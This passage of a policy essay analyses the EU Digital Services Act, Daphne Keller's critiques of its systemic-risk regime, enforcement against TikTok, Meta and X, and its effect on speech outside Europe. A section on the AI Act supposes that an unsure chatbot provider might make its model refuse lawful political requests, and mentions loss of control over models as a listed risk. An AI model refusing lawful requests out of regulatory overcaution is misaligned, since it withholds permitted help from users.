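Turning off autoplay affects all videos alike, whatever their content. Changing recommendations is more delicate, because any new ranking will favor some posts over others. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), a commentary on the Meta finding, calls the finding's legal basis contestable and argues that the finding makes more sense as strategy and symbolism.

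The Commission came closest to regulating lawful speech on November 6, when it preliminarily found that TikTok had failed to assess and mitigate "rabbit holes" in its main feed. It objected to endless exposure to content about, for example, "sadness, isolation or body image" (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*). Officials said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, 2026, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*).

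The harm in this case depends partly on what the videos are about. To reduce it, TikTok might classify lawful videos as sad and recommend them less, which could also make a teenager's video about recovering from an eating disorder harder to find. Or it could limit repetition of any theme, including football, without choosing which subjects to restrict. Keller's warning will look justified if the Commission insists on the first approach, but if it accepts the second, regulating a system without regulating speech will look more feasible than she feared.

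Keller drew related distinctions in her *Statement of Daphne Keller* to the US Senate Commerce Committee in March 2026. It concerned Section 230 and the First Amendment, so her conclusions do not transfer directly to Europe. She approved of design rules that protect privacy, require accurate disclosures or let users choose among competing moderation services. She objected to laws nominally about design or "risk mitigation" that force platforms to change their speech rules, or laws that make them promote or demote lawful speech. She placed autoplay, infinite scroll and notifications between these two groups and advised Congress to wait for the courts. By that standard, the Commission's request that Meta disable autoplay is debatable, and an order to demote sad videos would be unacceptable. This is an inference, since she testified before the Commission made either finding.

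### Protections for lawful speech

Defenders of the Act can point out that Art. 34 makes free expression one of the rights a company must assess, and that Art. 35 requires companies to give particular consideration to fundamental rights when they choose safeguards. On this reading, a platform that deletes lawful posts to please a regulator would itself create a systemic risk. The text supports this reply, but enforcement does not yet. The Commission did not accuse a company of restricting too much lawful speech in any of the six cases, so the familiar incentive to remove too much remains.

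Courts offer another check. AliExpress plans to appeal its fine, according to *AliExpress hit with record EU fine* (Oelofse, 2026), and judges could use the case to clarify how thorough a risk assessment must be. But the case concerns counterfeit goods, so it is unlikely to settle what Art. 35 allows for lawful videos. And if a platform quietly changes its rules after a letter or a meeting, a court may have no formal decision to review.

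Some legal scholars defend the cycle of risk assessments and audits as a way to learn. They argue that appeals can help someone whose post was removed but cannot address harm that builds up over millions of recommendations. Since nobody knows the right safeguards in advance, companies can try some, publish the results and improve them in response to criticism, without the Commission itself setting the standards for speech.

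Meta's record on scam advertisements is a discouraging example. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (December 3, 2026), the European Commission said that this risk had remained largely unchanged over the company's first four annual assessments. If that is right, Meta learned little from assessing itself, though the assessments did leave a written record that the Commission could use against it.

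### General-purpose AI models

The EU's 2024 AI Act also uses the term "systemic risk" in its rules for the most powerful general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots. Keller does not appear to have drawn the parallel herself. She used her ChatGPT experiment to examine platform laws and did not discuss how to regulate the chatbot. Calvet-Bademunt applied her critique to the AI Act in November 2024.

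The AI Act defines systemic risk by a model's reach or its foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Lawmakers identified the models concerned by the computing power used to train them, as the think tank CERRE (2025) notes. Since August 2025, providers have had to test these models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice singles out four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

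Several of Keller's points also apply to the AI Act. There is no agreed measure of harm to society as a whole, and Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, calls systemic risk in the AI Act a "flexible yet uncertain legal category." The AI Act requires no yearly audit like the one in Art. 37 of the DSA, but officials who review a provider's safety documents may still find it easier to check procedures than results. Large developers can best afford the work, though most small ones fall below the computing threshold. Chatbots also produce text that would be lawful if a person published it. Calvet-Bademunt asks whether content that promotes a protest or opposes abortion could count as a systemic risk. A provider that is unsure might make its model refuse such requests.

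Her objection has much less force when a model helps someone break into a hospital's network. That danger is more like the chargers sold on Temu than the napalm photograph, because little or no lawful speech is at stake and testers can check whether the attack works. Kaminski and Selbst (2026) describe the AI Act as built on product safety law, with later provisions on general-purpose models that depart from it. The comparison with products still fits when the risk is a cyberattack.

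The objection also does not protect the sexual images of children that people made with Grok, the chatbot on X, in late 2025 and early 2026. Vergnolle (2026) puts their number at 23,000 or more in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. The Commission is investigating X over Grok under the DSA. Scott and Jahangir found that X's 2026 risk assessment discussed synthetic intimate imagery mostly as something people make elsewhere.

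## Three ways the Act can affect speech outside Europe

Most large platforms apply one set of rules to all their users, so a European regulator who influences those rules may also affect what people can post in Ohio or Nairobi. American politicians often call this "censorship," but the word covers three possibilities. The Act could legally require platforms to remove posts outside Europe. Platforms could change their worldwide rules in response to the Act without being legally required to. Or other governments could pass similar laws. Keller denies that the Act requires removals outside Europe, but she has warned about voluntary changes and advised other governments not to copy the Act too soon.

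### What the Act requires outside Europe

Keller addressed the legal claim in a September 2025 primer for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. She wrote that she had spent twenty years resisting cross-border demands to suppress speech and would be "up in arms" if the EU were really censoring Americans. But in her reading, nothing in the Act requires platforms to change what American users can see and share.

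She starts with the provisions on scope. Art. 1 sets rules for online services in the EU's internal market. Art. 2 applies them to services offered to people or businesses in the EU, wherever the provider is based, as Recital 7 confirms. (Recitals are introductory paragraphs that guide how an EU law is interpreted.) Under Art. 3, a company offers a service in the EU if people there can use the service and the company has a "substantial connection" to the EU, such as an office, a significant number of users, or marketing aimed at a member state. Recital 8 lists signs of such targeting, including a local currency or a domain like .fr, and specifies that a website being technically accessible from the EU is not enough.

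The Act therefore probably doesn't cover an American hobby forum that a few Belgians happen to read, though it does cover Facebook. Keller argues that even Facebook's duties apply only to the service it provides in the EU. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner who now oversees the Act, took the same position in a February 2025 letter to Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee. She wrote that the Act "applies exclusively within the European Union."

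The articles on scope mainly determine which companies the Act covers, and they are less clear about where a covered company must apply its rules. Art. 34 supports Keller's argument on this point because it concerns systemic risks in the EU. A post written in Texas can contribute to such a risk once Europeans see it, but the platform can hide the post in Europe and leave it up in Texas.

Platforms usually use geo-blocking to hide content only where it is illegal. For example, a platform can hide a post denying the Holocaust from users in Germany, where such posts are illegal, and keep it visible in the United States. Keller notes that the EU's highest court has endorsed this approach and that media companies use it to enforce territorial copyright licenses. People can get around the block with a VPN, which disguises their location. She accepts this, partly because researchers and persecuted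 groups depend on VPNs.

Keller concedes that EU countries may order worldwide removals under their own laws. In two 2019 rulings, the Court of Justice of the EU declined to rule this out. *Glawischnig-Piesczek* concerned a Facebook post that called an Austrian politician a "corrupt oaf" and a "traitor," insults that many other countries allow. The Court held that the EU directive that preceded the Act did not prohibit a global removal order, and left the matter to Austrian and international law. As far as Keller knows, the Austrian courts never issued such an order in that case. In *Google v. CNIL*, the French data protection regulator wanted Google to apply the "right to be forgotten" to search results worldwide. The Court held that EU privacy law did not require this, but that national authorities could still order it in specific cases. Keller worked on the issue for Google until 2014.

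The gap is somewhat wider than her primer suggests. She cites Recital 36 for the principle that a removal order should reach no further than "strictly necessary," and quotes the Commission's view that content illegal in one member state should generally be removed only there. *A Clear-Eyed Look at the EU's Digital Rules* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025) quotes exceptions in the recital that she leaves out. An order may go further if the content is illegal under EU law itself, or if the authority thinks "the rights at stake require a wider territorial scope." The authority must then respect international law and consider comity, the deference that courts show to other countries' laws. "Wider" could mean the rest of the EU, but the mention of comity suggests that the drafters were also thinking of countries outside it. Keller's main claim still holds because the recital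 does not itself order any removals, though it does show that the drafters expected some orders to cross borders.

Courts around the world rarely order platforms to remove content globally. Keller thinks this is because courts don't want foreign courts to do the same to them. Canada's Supreme Court upheld such an order against Google in 2017, in a trade secrets dispute that Keller had worked on at an earlier stage. In 2024 an Australian court refused to make X remove posts worldwide that linked to footage of a knife attack, since X had already geo-blocked them in Australia. More than 30 European and American scholars have proposed a political agreement in which the EU and the US would each promise not to impose its speech rules on the other's citizens.

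### One set of rules for every country

A platform may change its rules everywhere even when no legal order requires it. Keller explains that one worldwide moderation system is simpler and cheaper to run and less prone to errors. Broadening the platform's own prohibitions may even cost less than paying lawyers to work out which posts break which country's law. If a platform bans a whole category of insults, its moderators don't need to understand Austrian defamation law, but Americans can no longer post those insults either.

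This is one form of the "Brussels effect," the spread of EU rules beyond the EU because companies apply them everywhere or other states copy them. American platforms also exported American speech norms for years, and activists abroad complain that US copyright law suppresses posts that are legal in their countries. Keller thinks Europe may now be the larger exporter of speech rules.

In her November 2022 Verfassungsblog post, she had predicted that people everywhere would benefit from clearer speech policies, better explanations of recommendation algorithms, and better tools for communicating with users who report posts or have their posts reported. But she feared the burden on new companies and the prospect of private deals between platforms and officials. Facebook, YouTube, Microsoft and Twitter had already negotiated a hate speech code with the EU and built a controversial filter for terrorist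 content. She expected such companies to "readily make concessions to European regulators in order to protect their own businesses."

The 2025 primer is more reassuring. In it, Keller writes that platforms typically apply speech rules globally "for economic reasons – not political ones." The two texts don't contradict each other on the law, since she never claimed that the Act requires global rules. They also partly answer different questions, because political pressure may explain why a platform adopts a rule that it then applies everywhere to save money. The two motives can also overlap, since a company that wants to avoid a fine has an economic reason to please a regulator.

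Keller admits in the primer that she has raised the worry about appeasement herself. Her example comes from the United States, where Meta switched in January 2025 to speech rules that President Trump preferred. But her conclusion that the Act is "not the problem" goes further than her argument allows. If officials press a company for stricter rules and the company has only one set worldwide, the pressure will affect people outside Europe whether or not the officials intended it.

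American law offers those people little help. In *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014), supporters of Chinese democracy living in the US alleged that the search engine Baidu had hidden their website at the Chinese government's request. The court held that Baidu had a First Amendment right to set its own content policies, even for that purpose. In CSIS's *Does the EU’s Digital Services Act Violate Freedom of Speech?*, Richard Wennberg notes that states such as Texas and Florida have tried to limit platforms' power to moderate, but US courts have repeatedly held that the government can't force private companies to carry speech.

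### Which parts of the Act are likely to spread

The law professors Martin Husovec and Jennifer Urban were less confident than Keller that the Act's benefits would spread. In Verfassungsblog's *Will the DSA have the Brussels Effect?* (2024), they argued that its voluntary influence outside Europe would probably be "modest." For each duty, they asked whether a company could confine it to Europe and how much extending it would cost. Companies already seemed to offer the Act's opt-out from recommendation systems only in the EU. Handling appeals against every reduction in a post's visibility is expensive, so few companies would offer them elsewhere unless the law required it. Out-of-court settlement can't work in countries that have no certified bodies. Companies might also worry that adopting European practices voluntarily would make it easier for lawmakers elsewhere to require them.

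Husovec and Urban thought the procedures for handling reports and complaints were the most likely to spread outside Europe, because running one system may cost less than running two. They compared the Act to the shipping container, a standard that a whole industry could organize around. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act had already served as such a standard, as companies used its takedown procedure for many complaints unrelated to copyright.

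That statute also shows how Americans could miss out on the protections the EU's Act gives users. Under the statute, a platform risks far more by leaving up a film clip that infringes copyright than by wrongly removing a lawful one. The EU's Act offsets this imbalance with duties toward the person who posted the clip. Husovec and Urban therefore expected companies that can separate the two markets to treat users' posts more even-handedly in Europe than in the US.

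Early complaints fit their forecast. A January commentary in Euronews (2024) said the Act was already producing results in Europe but seemed to repeat a familiar pattern in which companies sell their best products in only a handful of countries. It urged platforms to extend the new protections to the rest of the world. The piece appeared before the Act applied in full and is an appeal to companies, so it is weak evidence of what they did later.

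### The House Judiciary Committee's documents

The House Judiciary Committee's Republican majority argues that the EU has exported its speech restrictions, and supports this with company records obtained by subpoena. The committee's July 2025 staff report, *The Foreign Censorship Threat*, relies heavily on papers from a closed workshop the Commission held that May. One exercise treated a fictional user's comment, "we need to take back our country," as illegal hate speech. The discussion questions included how platforms should update their "terms and conditions" to reflect the risks they find.

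The Committee concluded that the Commission expects worldwide changes, because platforms generally have only one set of terms. That is an inference, since the questions the Committee quotes don't mention users outside Europe. A second report, the House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026), says the Commission recommended "continuous review of [global] community guidelines" at the same workshop, but the Committee added the word "global".

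TikTok's internal papers in the second report are much better evidence. According to one document, the "primary motivation" for a round of changes begun in July 2023 was "to achieve compliance with the Digital Services Act." A March 2024 summary describes the updates as "mainly related" to that goal, as the legal team had advised. TikTok's guidelines apply worldwide. The new rules covered "misinformation that undermines public trust" and media "presented out of context." TikTok also barred "marginalizing speech," including coded statements that "normalize inequitable treatment," from its main feed, a milder step than removing it.

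These papers show that the Act influenced the speech rules for Americans on at least one very large platform, and much of the speech those rules restrict is lawful in the US. Keller anticipated this better in her 2022 warning than in her primer. The quoted passages do not show that the Commission asked for these particular rules or that every change made the guidelines stricter. Art. 14 requires clear terms of service, so some revisions may have put existing practice into writing. The title of one exhibit, "Policy Accuracy and Transparency & Community Guidelines Accessibility," suggests that clarity was among TikTok's aims.

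The Committee also found cases in which officials asked directly about American content. In late 2022, after platforms had ignored fact-checkers' requests to remove an American documentary about vaccines, the Commission told the platforms to look into it and reply in writing. YouTube answered that it had removed the film for violating its policies. This case is troubling, but it happened under a voluntary code on disinformation, months before the largest platforms' duties under the Act began. These codes may not have been entirely voluntary, since Google employees wrote in June 2023 that the company didn't "really have a choice" about taking part.

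Other examples are weaker. In May 2024 the staff of Věra Jourová, then a Commission vice president, told TikTok that she wanted to discuss preparations for both EU and US elections. The Committee infers from the Commission's record that she wanted more censorship, but it does not quote her or her staff asking for it. The July report also describes a French police demand in June 2023, before X had to comply with the Act, that X remove an American account's post about immigration.

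The Committee also objects that the December 2025 decision against X entitles researchers around the world to Americans' data. If that reading is right, the Act does have a direct legal effect outside Europe. However, it lets researchers study posts and does not require X to remove any.

### Replies to the Committee

According to Thunder's commentary *Republican House Judiciary Committee Report Documents Political Censorship in EU*, which sides with the Committee, a Commission spokesman called the 2026 allegations "Pure nonsense. Completely unfounded." That reply does not explain TikTok's papers. A more specific review by the French news outlet TF1 Info, summarized in Particle News' *House Judiciary Report Says EU’s DSA Reaches Beyond Europe*, found that the Committee had confused nonbinding guidelines with legal duties. In one Slovak case, the Commission had flagged 63 accounts, but TikTok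 banned only 19 after checking them against its own rules, so it was evidently able to refuse most of the request.

The first report also drew replies in Washington. The House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *Debunking Republicans’ Misleading Report on the EU’s Digital Services Act (DSA)* compares the Act's treatment of illegal content with American laws on copyright and child sexual abuse material. The advocacy group Public Knowledge argues in *The Censorship Alarm Is Ringing in the Wrong Direction* that Congress is raising unsubstantiated fears about Europe while ignoring threats to free speech at home. Neither reply addresses the TikTok papers, which the Committee published later.

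The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights summarizes letters that the scholars who proposed a US-EU agreement sent to Jordan and Virkkunen before a House hearing in September 2025. The scholars acknowledged that officials could abuse Arts. 34 and 35 to suppress lawful speech. But they argued that EU law forbids this and requires "content-agnostic" enforcement, meaning regulators may not favor or disfavor particular lawful content. They asked for a more explicit statement of that principle.

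Keller does not appear to have responded to either report by name. In her primer, published after the first report, she rejects its central charge in general terms, but she wrote the primer before the TikTok papers became public. In her March 2026 statement to the Senate, she said that protecting lawful but unpopular speech from government "jawboning," or informal pressure, "is not a partisan issue." Her example was pressure on broadcasters from the chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission. The same principle seems to cover the European Commission's inquiry about the vaccine film, though she did not mention it.

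Together with Husovec and Urban's analysis, the TikTok papers suggest that Americans might get stricter rules without the means to challenge mistakes. New prohibitions can spread easily because they belong to a worldwide set of rules, while expensive protections such as appeals can remain in Europe. So far the evidence comes from only a few companies and features.

### Copies in other countries

In 2022 Keller advised other lawmakers to wait a few years before passing anything like the Act, so they could learn from its successes and failures. She suggested that the US meanwhile pass a real privacy law and make it easier for new services to connect with today's large platforms and draw users away from them. She also warned that slightly different rules in every country would waste platforms' resources, especially those of small platforms. To address this, she suggested a "modular" approach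 from Susan Ness, a former US communications regulator, and Chris Riley, in which countries would share standard legal language where they agree and write their own rules where they have reason to differ.

Keller was firmer in a short video for Stanford CIS's *The Brussels Effect*. She called the Act "generally a good law" but said it had not reached "a maturity level that makes export a responsible choice." Her reason was that it gives officials powers that many experts from the Global South have long considered dangerous in the hands of their own governments. She named the risk assessment process and the designation of trusted flaggers, organizations whose reports of illegal content must get priority from platforms.

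Keller did not mention courts in the published remarks, but they matter to the argument. In her primer she relies on European courts to stop officials who stretch the Act, and a country can copy Arts. 34 and 35 without having courts that would do the same. Even strong courts may not be enough, since the most conspicuous recent global removal orders came from Brazil's Supreme Court, where, as Keller notes, a single justice held unusual authority over them.

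The House Judiciary Committee lists several countries that it believes have imitated the Act or are trying to:

| Country | Law or proposal | Evidence of a link to the Act |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Online Safety Act, passed in 2023 | The Committee calls it an imitation |
| Brazil | "Fake news bill," not adopted as of February 2026 | A study found 25 citations of the Act |
| India | Proposed Digital India Act | Analysts have compared the two |
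| Australia, Malaysia, South Korea | New digital laws | The Committee sees "hallmarks" of the Act, citing a law firm's overview |

Brazil's bill has the best-documented link to the Act. The British example is doubtful, because in 2022 Keller was already describing the UK's plans to regulate harmful speech as a different model. For the other countries, the Committee offers evidence that their rules resemble the Act, but not that they were copied from it.

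The list also mixes the parts of the Act that Keller admires with those she fears. A government that borrows the Act's notices and appeals gives users a way to challenge a platform, but if it borrows only the power to supervise "systemic risks", it gains a new way to pressure platforms without giving its citizens a remedy when their posts disappear.
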